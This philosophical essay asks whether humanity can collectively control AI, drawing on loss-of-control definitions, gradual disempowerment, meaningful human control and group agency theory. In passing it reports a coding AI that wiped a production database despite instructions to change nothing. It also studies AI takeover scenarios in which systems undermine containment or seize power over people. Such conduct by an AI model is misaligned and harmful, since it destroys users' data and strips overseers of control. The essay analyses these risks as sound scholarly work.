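# Can humanity be in control of AI? Group agency, social choice and weaker forms of collective control

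## The claim that humanity must stay in control of AI

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now operate computers, write programs and carry out research projects, and their makers expect them to take a growing part in building their successors. Governments, companies and campaigners have responded with much the same demand, that humanity must stay in control of AI. The demand assumes that humanity is the sort of thing that can control anything. Philosophers, economists and political theorists were debating that assumption long before the present AI systems existed, asking whether a large group can have a will of its own and whether any voting procedure could identify it.

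### Who controls, and what

On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he had launched with the prime minister of Norway. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) Its 22 signatories, most of them heads of state or government, write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies to test models before release, governments to coordinate standards, and members of the United Nations (UN) to explore a new international institution. Any of these could count as human control, and the signatories do not choose between them. China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, did not join the call, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The call is not binding and sets no threshold at which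 states would have to intervene, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants to ensure that "humans remain in control of the future", which is a much broader goal than being able to switch off a machine. This raises the question of which humans would be in control. In a companion post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Those people are OpenAI's own, so even if the statement is true, readers can't tell from it whether anyone outside the company has a say. Pachocki seems aware of this problem, since he also warns of extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

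The bluntest wording comes from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, issued after a meeting in New Orleans: "Humanity must remain in control." The declaration gives the off-switch to "human operators", requires "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society, and would prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is both a broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public buy-in. Operators, voters and scientists may well disagree, and the declaration does not settle who would then prevail. Perhaps the text should not be read too strictly, since its signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The endorsing bodies listed on its site are varied, and include a teachers' union, a congress of Christian leaders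 and the campaign group Pause AI.

Some versions of the demand are much easier to meet. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. A single officer who confirms each strike would meet this requirement, without humanity as a whole doing anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is more careful, but it also leaves open which humans must have control. It counts control as lost when humans have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it back or shut it down.

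It matters which humans are in control, because preventing AI from ruling does not ensure that people in general do. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, counts both a future controlled by AI and one controlled by a small group of unelected humans as bad outcomes, even if everyone is materially well off. Avoiding both requires something like *collective control*, the ability of many people, through some procedure, to decide what they want and reliably bring it about.

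### Intent alignment

Much of the technical work on AI safety has a more modest aim, *intent alignment*. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or operator wants, where the operator is whoever runs the system or builds it into a product. Such a system may still fail through ignorance or lack of skill, but it does not pursue some other aim. Pachocki uses "goal alignment" for nearly the same idea, whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. He distinguishes this from value alignment, the ability to act on good principles even when instructions are unclear or conflict, and thinks value alignment is the one that is important in the long run.

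Suppose engineers succeed completely in making every AI system try to do what its user wants, and do it well. Several billion people and firms would each have an AI serving them faithfully, but none of them would have a say in the combined effect. Some of their wishes conflict. If a tenant's AI drafts a complaint and the landlord's AI drafts the reply, the dispute may go to whoever can afford the better system, even though both are perfectly aligned. Other wishes don't obviously conflict, but fulfilling them all still produces a result that nobody asked for.

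In a simple invented economy, ten firms sell their goods to one another's employees. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves 5 million a year, but its former employees have less to spend, which reduces the ten firms' combined profit by 8 million, or 0.8 million each. Whatever the other nine do, a firm gains 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 million by replacing its staff, so every owner tells her AI to go ahead. Once all ten have done so, each firm has saved 5 million but lost 10 × 0.8 = 8 million, leaving it 3 million worse off than before. The employees have also lost their wages.

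All ten systems did as their owners told them. Aligning them more closely with the owners would not have helped, because each owner wanted what she asked for, given what the others were going to do anyway. A binding agreement among the ten would have helped, but no owner can get one just by instructing her AI. The other nine owners have to agree, and so do the employees if they are to have any say.

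One may object that this is not new. Nobody has joint control over the sum of all market transactions today, and in many countries people live tolerably well without it. That is a fair point. The question then is why the lack of control has been tolerable so far, and whether the reason will last.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that humanity may not stay in control of AI. They use the title phrase to mean a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a takeover by any machine.

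Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that these large systems broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and with no guarantee. People keep them that way partly by explicit means, such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. They also do it implicitly, without anyone intending it. The systems run on human labour and thought, so whoever wants them to run well has to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing. A customer can buy coffee because she has money, and she mostly has money because she can do work that somebody needs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that payment for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century, so the economy is mainly people producing things for people.

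States have depended on people in the same way, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers needed an educated workforce and a motivated army, which gave them a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Culture depends on people less closely, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them.

If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, they no longer get their money mainly from wages, so their spending has less influence, and employers don't need the labor that a strike withholds. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can therefore be less responsive to its population. Automated police do not refuse orders.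 Elections might go on as before but have less and less effect. The argument depends on the claim that people lose their implicit control over the system first, and that their explicit control then weakens because it depended on the implicit control.

People would hand so much over to AI mainly because of competition. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to a firm that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Where markets or states already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may also collect those rewards more efficiently than people did.

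Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to rescue another only moves the burden. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them for its revenue. Companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the milder version they stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer affect what happens. In the harsher one they can no longer compete for land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all of this could happen while each individual AI system follows its goals.

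The evidence for this argument consists of plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, and the paper concedes that the implicit tie is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen the world without it. Norway complicates the comparison with oil states. It has had a great deal of oil money for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can outlive the conditions that favoured them. But Norway had those institutions before it had the oil, and it still taxes its citizens' work and needs them to staff its ministries. Pensioners are also an awkward case, since they do little paid work and governments listen to them attentively, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. We can't infer much from either case about a country in which hardly anyone's work is needed, and whether AI will ever produce such a country is disputed. The argument does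 establish a serious conditional claim, that if AI displaces people from nearly all of this work, votes and purchases may not be enough to keep them in control, and intent alignment will not make up the difference.

On this account, people stand to lose *influence*, which is spread across billions of purchases, jobs, ballots and refusals. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that humanity currently steers the economy as a driver steers a car. But the remedies they call for include international coordination, limits on what AI systems may decide or own, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. People would have to decide on these together, which again raises the question of collective control.

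### Agents, group agents and aggregation rules

An *agent* here means something that has goals and a picture of how things are, and that acts on that picture to further its goals. A person looking for her keys is an agent, but a landslide isn't, however much it changes, because it has no goals.

A *group agent* is a group organised so that it forms its own judgments and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency. One example is a company that decides to leave a market, closes its shops there and remembers its reasons a year later. The drivers in a traffic jam are not a group agent, although each of them is an agent and together they cause the jam. Theorists disagree about exactly what a group needs in order to qualify, but size and a shared predicament, both of which humanity has, are clearly not enough.

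An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the judgments or preferences of individuals into one collective result. Majority voting is the most familiar example. Other rules require unanimity, give some members more weight than others, or adopt the view of one person. The choice of rule can matter as much as what the members think. If five members of a committee of nine favour a proposal and four oppose it, the proposal passes under simple majority but fails under a rule that requires two thirds.

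Better AI does not remove the need for such a rule. Among the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues list are AI delegates, systems that would argue faithfully for each person's interests and keep pace with faster negotiations. Even if everyone had a loyal delegate, the delegates would still need a way to combine eight billion people's instructions into one decision. A rule alone also does not make a group an agent. A worldwide opinion poll on AI would produce a collective result, but there might be nobody responsible for acting on it.

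A hypothetical case helps distinguish these ideas. Suppose the world's people fall into three equally large blocs, A, B and C, and must decide whether to pause the training of the most capable AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and during a pause nobody would train such models until people agreed to resume. Because the blocs are equal in size, it takes two of them to form a majority. They have no common government and have not yet agreed on an aggregation rule.

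People have begun to ask the real question, but not in a form that the world could answer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help prepare the means for a slowdown. That is one of nearly two hundred governments, and its president, according to VOA, opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Pachocki writes that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed", but there is currently no procedure by which "we all" could make that choice.

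Could the three blocs reach a decision that is consistent, belongs to the right people and would be carried out, so that it would make sense to say humanity had decided? If not, what weaker powers might people still have to correct, contest or reverse the course of AI?

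## What "in control" can mean

If the three blocs voted to pause training and the pause held, we could reasonably say that humanity was in control of AI. People also say humanity is in control when a technician can switch a machine off, which doesn't require a vote. Writers on AI risk use "control" in at least six senses, often without saying which they mean, and humanity can be in control in some of these senses but not others.

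### Operators and machines

In the narrowest sense, *operator control*, whoever runs an AI system can stop or correct it. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes this control as lost when a model has strayed from its authorised limits and a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar idea from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is concerned with people's ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also mentions a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database although its instructions were to change nothing. Perhaps someone could have switched it off a minute later, but by then the data had gone. Being able to stop a system is therefore less useful than it seems if nobody can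 correct it in time. Operator control also involves only the people running the system, and everyone else could oppose what they are doing.

*Meaningful human control* is more demanding. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many states endorsed it before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the fact that a human's presence is not enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the decision but controls very little. An officer who confirms each strike, as the reported understanding between Trump and Xi might require, could be in much the same position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

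The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend, and would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no errors, but only because it relied on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon that had so far hit only soldiers might have a similar fault that could not be detected from its record.

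The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is able to do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. The same person must be able to understand both. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one intends to misuse it. Meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that highly autonomous weapons might one day meet both conditions, given better technology, training and rules.

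In their test case, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that gains her an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what she wants for her reasons and she is clearly to blame. Meaningful human control therefore keeps someone responsible but does not guarantee that the goals are good.

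### Rulers and populations

The other senses concern whole societies. One is that *no AI holds decisive power*, meaning enough power to determine the course of events whatever humans do. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines what would follow if AI systems actively seized such power. The condition requires only that no AI have this power, so it would still hold if an asteroid killed everyone.

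A different claim is that *some humans hold decisive power*. If a council of five people commanded all the world's armed forces and the AI systems that supplied them, humans would be in control in this sense. The claim is probably false today, because although no AI rules the world, no government or company could determine the course of events if all the others opposed it.

*Broad influence* means that what people in general do and want affects how things turn out, whether or not anyone intends the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this influence through gradual disempowerment. The English language is an example of broad influence. Its speakers made it what it is and continue to change it, but they have never decided what it should become, and a speaker who detests a new word can only decline to use it.

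The remaining sense is *collective control*, in which many people jointly decide something and bring it about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly sums up control in general as the ability to "set and get goals". Suppose blocs A and B outvote C on the pause, but C's laboratories carry on training as before. The world has made a decision but is not in control, because it hasn't brought the pause about. Or suppose every laboratory stops after the vote, but only because an earthquake has cut off the supply of chips. The majority gets what it voted for but is still not in control, because the laboratories would have stopped even if it had voted the other way.

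### Loss of control

Loss of control is what people are afraid of, but defining it instead does not avoid these distinctions. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and the paper points out that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a case of it. Early writers mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a powerful system either crosses or does not, while more recent ones tend to treat it as a matter of degree.

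The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is close to the threshold view. It defines humans as having lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The previous edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses that wording. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether a loss counted if people could reverse it at enormous cost, and the new definition does count such a loss.

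The word "anyone" means that a system controlled by one person still counts as under control, whatever the rest of the world thinks of that person. In a footnote, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits that section to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them. It sets aside passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control erodes. The Singapore Consensus includes both. Gradual disempowerment is mostly passive, so the same event could count as a loss of control in the Singapore Consensus but fall outside the report's discussion.

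Stix and colleagues replace the threshold with two scales. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the damage already under way. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and judged 12 concrete enough to put a price on. From these they derived three grades:

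- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. They put its upper limit at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from the US government's threshold for an event of national importance.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

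The wiped database would presumably be a deviation. Official definitions differ so much that two officials could agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether humans had lost control of AI. Stix and colleagues argue that such an event counts as loss of control under the European code, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but would not have counted under the wording of the earlier International AI Safety Report.

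It is useful to separate severity from persistence, but Stix and colleagues do not quite do so, because they use the same estimate of economic cost as a proxy for both. Their graph therefore cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but permanent. The second possibility is the important one here. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the definition from the 2026 report, notes that if people cannot regain control, the result could be the lasting marginalisation of humanity rather than extinction. If people were comfortable but permanently powerless, the economic cost might be zero. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

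Nearly all of these definitions are about whether humans control AI systems. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from whether humans can still influence the world in the ways they want. They argue that people can lose that ability without any AI gaining control of anything, possibly through disruption alone.

### Three ways to lose power

Bales gives a more careful account of what humans might lose, starting with a distinction between two kinds of power. One person has *power over* another if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. This is not always objectionable. A good basketball coach has power over her players, but they have agreed to it and benefit from it. Bales calls this power *domination* when it is illegitimate.

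*Power to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Bales focuses mainly on the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing, and calls its loss *incapacitation*. The remaining form, *disenfranchisement*, happens to humanity as a species when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

Given this distinction, AI systems could become powerful without humans becoming correspondingly weak. Domination always has a victim, but a researcher who cures cancer gains power to do many things with her new wealth, and her patients gain some too. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power *to*, since money and technology are useful for almost any goal, so a further argument is needed to show that humans would lose by it. AI systems might take resources that people need, or might try to control people for their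 labour or to prevent their resistance. Bales notes that these motives for control require AI of middling ability, strong enough to control people but still in need of their labour or with reason to fear their resistance. He leaves open whether there would be such a stage.

The three forms can occur separately. If AI systems ran the world competently and kindly, people might be well fed, well housed and busy, but have no say in anything beyond their own households. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated, which is roughly the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. When a human government causes a famine, its subjects are incapacitated even though humans still make all the decisions.

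### A dictator with obedient AI

Suppose one woman owns every powerful AI system in the world. The systems follow the letter and spirit of her instructions and never malfunction. They run her farms and factories and make up her police and army, so nobody could hinder her by refusing to serve.

She has complete operator control, and her systems are perfectly intent-aligned. A human holds decisive power. This is not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because every system is under someone's control.

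No AI holds decisive power either, as long as she decides for herself what she wants. But if she asked her systems every morning what she ought to want, and always took their advice, it would be hard to say whether she or the systems were governing. This could happen even if the systems were fully obedient, because they would be giving advice she had asked for.

She meets the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because she understands her systems and knows that people blame her for what they do. The case of the unlawful attack suggests that she meets the tracking condition too, since her systems respond to her reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. But they leave open whose reasons a system must respond to. For self-driving cars, they answer that the car should follow the traffic rules that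 society has set through a public authority, and possibly not the driver's own interpretation of them. If an army or a food supply must also respond to the public's reasons, her systems fail the tracking condition. We therefore cannot decide whether she has meaningful human control without a view about who is entitled to direct an army or a food supply, and the theory does not provide one.

Broad influence has almost gone. Her subjects cannot put pressure on her by striking, since she does not need their work, and a boycott would not bother her. They can still plead with her or amuse her, but only while she is willing to listen. In Bales's terms she dominates them, and whether they are incapacitated depends on how she treats them. But *humanity* is not disenfranchised, because Bales counts the dictatorial whims of a single human as one way humans could keep their influence over civilisation.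 That is a reasonable definition for a study of AI takeover, but it means humanity can keep its influence even when the other eight billion people have almost none.

If the ruler were kind, she might commission honest polls every month and do whatever most people want. Her subjects would again have some influence, and for the moment policy might follow their wishes more closely than in many democracies. But they would still lack collective control, because she could stop reading the polls whenever she liked. Bales, citing the philosopher Philip Pettit, notes that someone can have power over people without ever using it.

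Nearly everything people usually ask for when they demand "human control" is therefore compatible with absolute rule by one person. It is also not always good for humans to keep control. As Bales remarks, a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from humans losing democratic control of it.

### If everyone agreed

A participant in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment suggested a concrete test of whether humanity is in control. In its extreme version, humanity is in control if whatever everyone chose would happen. The participant admitted that this was somewhat overstated, but the test looks attractive at first because it seems to require only that a united humanity get its way.

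Humanity would fail the unanimity test if every living person wanted to switch off an AI system and the system kept running. But people are hardly ever unanimous, and the test applies only when they are. If just one person in a million dissented, there would be 8,000 dissenters, and the test would not apply. When A and B want a pause and C does not, we cannot use the test to decide whether a pause should follow or who ought to prevail. A dictatorship also passes the test, because the dictator is one of the people choosing in any unanimous choice, and whatever she chooses happens.

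The word "chose" is also ambiguous. In the invented economy of ten firms, all the owners and employees would rather that no firm replaced its staff than that every firm did, yet all ten firms replace their staff. If choosing means preferring one outcome to another, everyone chose the first outcome and got the second. If it means making a binding agreement, the owners never chose, because they had no way to make one. So the test is either too strict for an ordinary market to pass, or it assumes that people already have the procedure they would need to choose together.

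The same participant pointed out that liberal democracies already fail even the weaker test of majority control, under which a people is in control if whatever most of them chose would happen. Suppose most citizens of a country, even a large majority, want a particular company to shut down a data centre and stop running a certain model. They cannot be sure of getting this, and certainly not quickly, because the company has legal rights and can go to court, and the legislature has procedures to follow.

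These obstacles exist to protect individuals and minorities and to give people time to change their minds. If the majority test were right, a country could gain control of itself by abolishing its courts, which is hard to believe. It would be better to say that a people can exercise control partly by deciding in advance what its majorities may not do.

Another participant replied that large majorities can usually win in the end. If enough American voters cared about the data centre, members of Congress would have reason to pass a law, and the president would probably support it. This is often true, and it suggests that a public can control the rules without controlling each decision made under them. But it depends on representatives wanting what voters want, or having to act as though they did. That is less likely where a few people have much more power than the rest, which is the situation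 that makes people worry about control.

### Who, over what, how reliably and by what means

A claim that somebody is in control is incomplete until it specifies who controls what, how reliably and by what means. Chin and colleagues insist on specifying the who and the what, because one group can be in control while another in the same situation is not, and because people can lose control of something minor while keeping control of what matters more to them. They also require that whoever is in control achieves goals reliably, and they mention the psychologist Ellen Skinner's distinction between the agents, means and ends of control.

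"Humanity controls whether to pause AI training" could therefore mean several things. The people in control might be all the inhabitants of A, B and C, or only their three heads of government. They might control only the training of new models, while companies remain free to use existing models as they like. The pause might hold only until a laboratory expects a large profit from breaking it, or it might hold even then. They might use a treaty that lets inspectors enter data centres, or they might only appeal to people's consciences.

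Under *collective control*, a large public makes the decision, and each member has a real share in it, so that no ruler or small group can simply set the result aside. What the public controls varies and need not be everything. Its decision has to take effect in most of the circumstances likely to arise, including those in which powerful people dislike it, and a different decision would have led to a different outcome. The public decides through a procedure that its members can actually use, which may deliberately restrict what a majority can do. Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The residents of a town may have a good deal of collective control over its parks and schools but none over a data centre ten miles away.

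## Whether humanity can be an agent

The residents of a town can have some collective control over its parks because the town has a council, with a budget and staff who do what the council decides. Humanity has nothing of the kind. A sceptic might conclude that humanity is not in control of AI, or of anything else:

1. Only agents control things.
2. So a group controls something only if the group is itself an agent or some agent acts for it.
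3. Humanity is not an agent, and no agent acts for it.
4. So humanity controls nothing.
5. So humanity has no control that it could lose to AI.

If the sceptic is right, people who demand that humanity stay in control are asking it to keep something it never had. Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the similar claim that we never had control and so cannot lose it. Someone could believe that for other reasons, such as thinking that history is mostly luck. The sceptic's argument is narrower, since it allows that firms and governments control a great deal.

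A similar argument comes up in moral philosophy. Some people think that humanity as a whole has an obligation to end severe poverty. Their critics reply that an obligation to do something requires the ability to do it, that only agents can do things, and that humanity is not an agent. Wringe, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is not an agent, but still thinks it could have such obligations. Part of his reply also helps answer the sceptic about control, although control requires more than obligation does.

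### What makes something an agent

The account of agency that best suits groups comes from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They begin with a small robot that moves among cylinders and sets upright any that have fallen over. The robot has *representations*, states that register how things are, for example that a cylinder is on its side. It also has *motivations*, states that register how things should be, in this case with every cylinder upright. Finally, it can process both kinds of state and "act on their basis" (List and Pettit, quoted in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, 2016). List and Pettit hold that something is an agent if and only if it has all three features.

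The three features have to work together, so an agent also needs some rationality. Its representations must respond to evidence, its attitudes must not contradict one another too badly, and its actions must make sense given what it believes and wants. List and Pettit do not require perfect rationality, because that would exclude people. But if the robot set cylinders upright on Mondays and knocked them over on Tuesdays for no apparent reason, we would stop saying that it wanted them upright.

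These conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so a group could meet them. List thinks that firms, courts and states literally meet them, as Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*.

Other philosophers start from the mental states of people who act together. In Michael Bratman's standard example, two people each intend that they paint a house together, and each adjusts to what the other is doing. Bratman builds shared agency out of individual intentions that interlock in this way, without assuming a group mind. John Searle thinks shared agency also requires a "we-intention" that cannot be reduced to a set of individual intentions. In his example, people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it rains may move exactly as dancers do in a ballet, but only the dancers intend to do something together. For Margaret Gilbert, people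 become a "plural subject" by making a joint commitment. If two people have agreed to go for a walk together and one wanders off, the other has grounds for complaint.

Humanity clearly fails these tests. Most of the world's eight billion people have no intention about whether to pause AI training, let alone one that interlocks with a stranger's. Wringe observes that the less demanding theories of collective agency are mostly about small groups whose members can talk face to face, or nearly so, and are therefore unpromising for showing that humanity is an agent.

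But these theories also have trouble with large organisations. A car company can enter the Brazilian market even if its night cleaner has no intention that it do so and does not know that it is doing so. List and Pettit's conditions do not require every member to have an intention about what the group does, so humanity has a better chance of meeting them.

### From a crowd to humanity

Each person running from the rain has beliefs, a goal and the ability to run, but the crowd as a whole has no view on whether the shelter is big enough. Some crowds come closer to being agents. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe mentions the philosopher Larry May's view that the crowd that stormed the Bastille could bear responsibility for what it did. That crowd had something like a goal, and it certainly acted. But it had no settled way of forming a judgment, and nobody had the job of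 forming one for it. If half its members had thought the garrison was about to surrender and half that it was about to fire, the crowd would have had no opinion on the matter.

A well-run firm meets all of List and Pettit's conditions. Its accounts and reports represent how things are, its plans set goals, and its employees act on both. If the sales department forecasts growth and the finance department forecasts a slump, somebody has to find out which is right before the firm builds a new factory. Peter French, an early defender of corporate agency, located it in the firm's internal decision structure, meaning its organisational chart and decision rules. As Fourie describes his view, this structure turns individuals' intentions and actions into a decision of the firm.

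States do much the same on a larger scale, though often less consistently. A government may subsidise coal through one ministry and tax it through another, and the conflict may go unnoticed for years. The state can still be rational enough to count as an agent if its cabinet and courts resolve most such conflicts and its officials carry out the decisions. If officials ignored every law parliament passed, the state would lack the capacity to act, however clear its goals were.

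The United Nations is a mixed case. It collects statistics, its Charter gives it purposes, and it has a large staff. When it runs a refugee camp, it is about as much an agent as a firm is. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its resolutions, so the UN may be unable to settle on a goal on questions of war. It also depends on states for soldiers and most of its money. If it resolved to pause AI training, it would need governments to shut the data centres. And since its members are states, its decision might not be a decision by *humanity*.

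Humanity has more knowledge and power than any firm or state, because it includes everyone in all of them. But no procedure turns what people believe into what humanity believes. Some people want a pause in AI development and others do not, and we cannot say which humanity wants. Humanity was powerful enough to change the climate, but it did not do so on the basis of any belief or goal of its own, and nobody has the job of noticing when its activities undermine one another. Humanity therefore fails List and Pettit's conditions and French's. Wringe notes that a world state or a worldwide federation might give humanity a decision structure, but that anyone who claims humanity already has one faces a heavy burden of proof.

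The sceptic's further claim, that no agent acts *for* humanity, is less obvious. The World Health Organization, a UN agency, coordinated the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and its assembly declared the disease gone in 1980. Hardly anyone wanted to keep smallpox, so it seems fair to say that the organisation and the governments that worked with it acted for humanity. A pause in AI training is different, because people disagree about whether to have one. Nobody can make a promise about AI on humanity's behalf that binds everyone else. The leaders who joined the Finnish president's call for control could commit at most their own governments.

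### The case against group agents

Some philosophers deny that even a firm is an agent. Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie considers the strongest sustained one, argues that actions always originate in a firm's members. In his view, the firm shapes their intentions to some extent and carries them out, but it has no conscious mind that could hold an intention of its own. We may speak of it as if it had one, either by analogy with people or because the law treats it that way.

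Kirk Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion by examining sentences about groups. On his analysis, "We lifted the piano" means only that each of us did something that helped raise the piano, although the sentence seems to be about one thing, the group, that did the lifting. He extends the analysis to firms and states, whose members contribute through their roles.

Sceptics about group agents can also draw an argument from the theory of team reasoning, which the economist Robert Sugden developed with Natalie Gold. In team reasoning, a person asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out the best combination of actions and then does her part. All of this reasoning happens in individuals' heads, so if it explains why teams succeed, we may not need to suppose that the team thinks as well.

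List and Pettit agree that a group can act only if its members act, but they deny that its judgments simply repeat those of its members. When a committee decides several connected questions by majority vote, it can contradict itself even though no member does (the discursive dilemma). To stay consistent, it may have to adopt a conclusion that most members reject. Someone who knew only the members' views on that conclusion would then wrongly predict what the committee does. List argues more generally that social science could not make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals.

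Critics can answer that we could know the members' aims as well as their opinions. Members who foresee how the committee will combine their votes may misreport what they think about one question to get the answer they want on another. To predict the result, we would need to know each member's aims, and imagining a committee that reasons from its own premises could mislead us. This objection is serious where a few members know each other well. It is weaker for a firm with 100,000 employees, since nobody could trace all their strategies, and knowing what the firm is trying to do may be much more useful.

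If Velasquez or Ludwig is right, that does little to help the sceptic about humanity. A firm would then control its factories only through managers who act for it, and a state would control its borders only through its officials. But a state would still differ from humanity, because people in a state have roles in which they can act for everyone else, and on most questions nobody has such a role for humanity. If people created those roles, humanity could be in control in the same way as a state, whether or not either was really an agent.

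### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

One way around the dispute is to ask when treating a group as a single agent predicts what it will do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) develop this idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. In the main version of their account, something is an agent with a given utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome, if it does whatever has the highest expected score in all circumstances. A stone would meet this definition with a utility function that gives every outcome the same score, so they call an agent non-trivial only if a change in circumstances can change what it does.

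For a group, they compare a detailed model, which contains every member, with a simple one, in which the group is a single decision-maker. One translation rule, τ, converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. Another, ω, does the same for interventions, such as a new tax. The simple model is a faithful summary if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

τ(outcomes of the detailed model after *y*) = outcomes of the simple model after ω(*y*),

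where the two sides must agree on how probable each outcome is. So we can intervene on the members and then summarise the result, or summarise the intervention and apply it to the imaginary single agent, and we should get the same answer. If the single decision-maker in such a model acts rationally towards some goal, the group is a collective agent with that goal. It is not enough for the simple model to fit what the group has done so far, because it must also predict what the group would do if things were different.

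A group's members do not have to share its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a common two-part design for learning machines. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the machine as a whole acts as an agent that tries to maximise the reward, even though neither part does.

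They also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose that each member follows a fixed policy, regardless of other people's policies and of what is at stake. Suppose also that the simple model keeps all the information to which the group's choices respond, and that every intervention in the model corresponds to some real intervention on the members. Then the group is not a non-trivial agent, however many members it has. This does not settle whether humanity can be an agent, since people respond to each other all the time.

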